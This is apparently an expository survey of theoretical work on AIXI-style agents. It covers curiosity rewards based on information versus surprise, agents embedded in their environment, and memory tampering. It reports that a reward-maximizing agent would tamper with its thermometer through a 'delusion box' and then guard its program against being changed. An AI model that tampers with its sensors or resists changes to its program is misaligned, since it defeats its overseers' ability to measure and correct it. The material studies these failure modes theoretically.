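The agent rewarded for surprise is indifferent between heating and the coin on the first morning. After one "cold" reading it prefers the coin, and it may never find out which heater it has. The agent rewarded for information keeps heating. It can't collect rewards forever, because there is only 1 bit to learn about which of the two equally likely heaters it has.

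If every candidate environment is deterministic, each H(ν) is 0 and information equals surprise. Ring and Orseau's agent therefore works as they intended in the deterministic setting they chose. Information and surprise differ only when there is noise, but almost every real sensor produces some, so a designer who adds a curiosity bonus to another goal should reward information rather than surprise.

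### When the agent is part of its environment

This approach assumes that nothing in the environment can change the agent's policy, even when the agent leaves its sensors alone. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but never expects the game to alter their brain. The comparison fails for a robot, because a leak or the robot itself could damage its computer.

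In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They add a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 as long as its program is unchanged. Under certain conditions, the best policy for a reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box is the same as the survival agent's. In their special case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a simple one that always sets the reward to 0. The box delivers a reward of 1 as long as the original program runs, so the agent maximizes reward by preserving its program. The greenhouse agent would tamper with its thermometer and then keep its computer dry so that its program could keep running.

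The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it uses the box. The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because it has to watch the world to stay safe, but doing so leads to wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, but survival alone gives it no utility, so it still has to explore.

A survival goal can also make mistakes permanent, as with the agent that never heated because it predicted that heating might damage its thermometer. If the survival agent considers it likely enough that an action would delete its program, even for a single step, it never tries that action again.

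The agent's record of its history is another weak point. Every utility function in the framework takes a history as input and is defined on the assumption that the history is accurate. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) observes that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can change it. In some such environments, only an agent that chooses its actions at random can behave optimally. If someone edits the greenhouse log overnight, the utility function will still assign a definite value to the false history.

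Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to put an agent like AIXI inside its environment. Reflective AIXI includes environments as complex as itself among its hypotheses, so it can consider other agents of its own kind. A program can approximate it increasingly well over time, which nobody has shown for AIXI. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how it would treat the possibility of improving itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. This leaves nothing out, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

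Wyeth and Hutter also have a partial remedy for joint AIXI's failure against an adversary. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 removes the failure in every deterministic environment, because the agent eventually predicts the next percept almost perfectly, whatever actions it takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but the question is still open.
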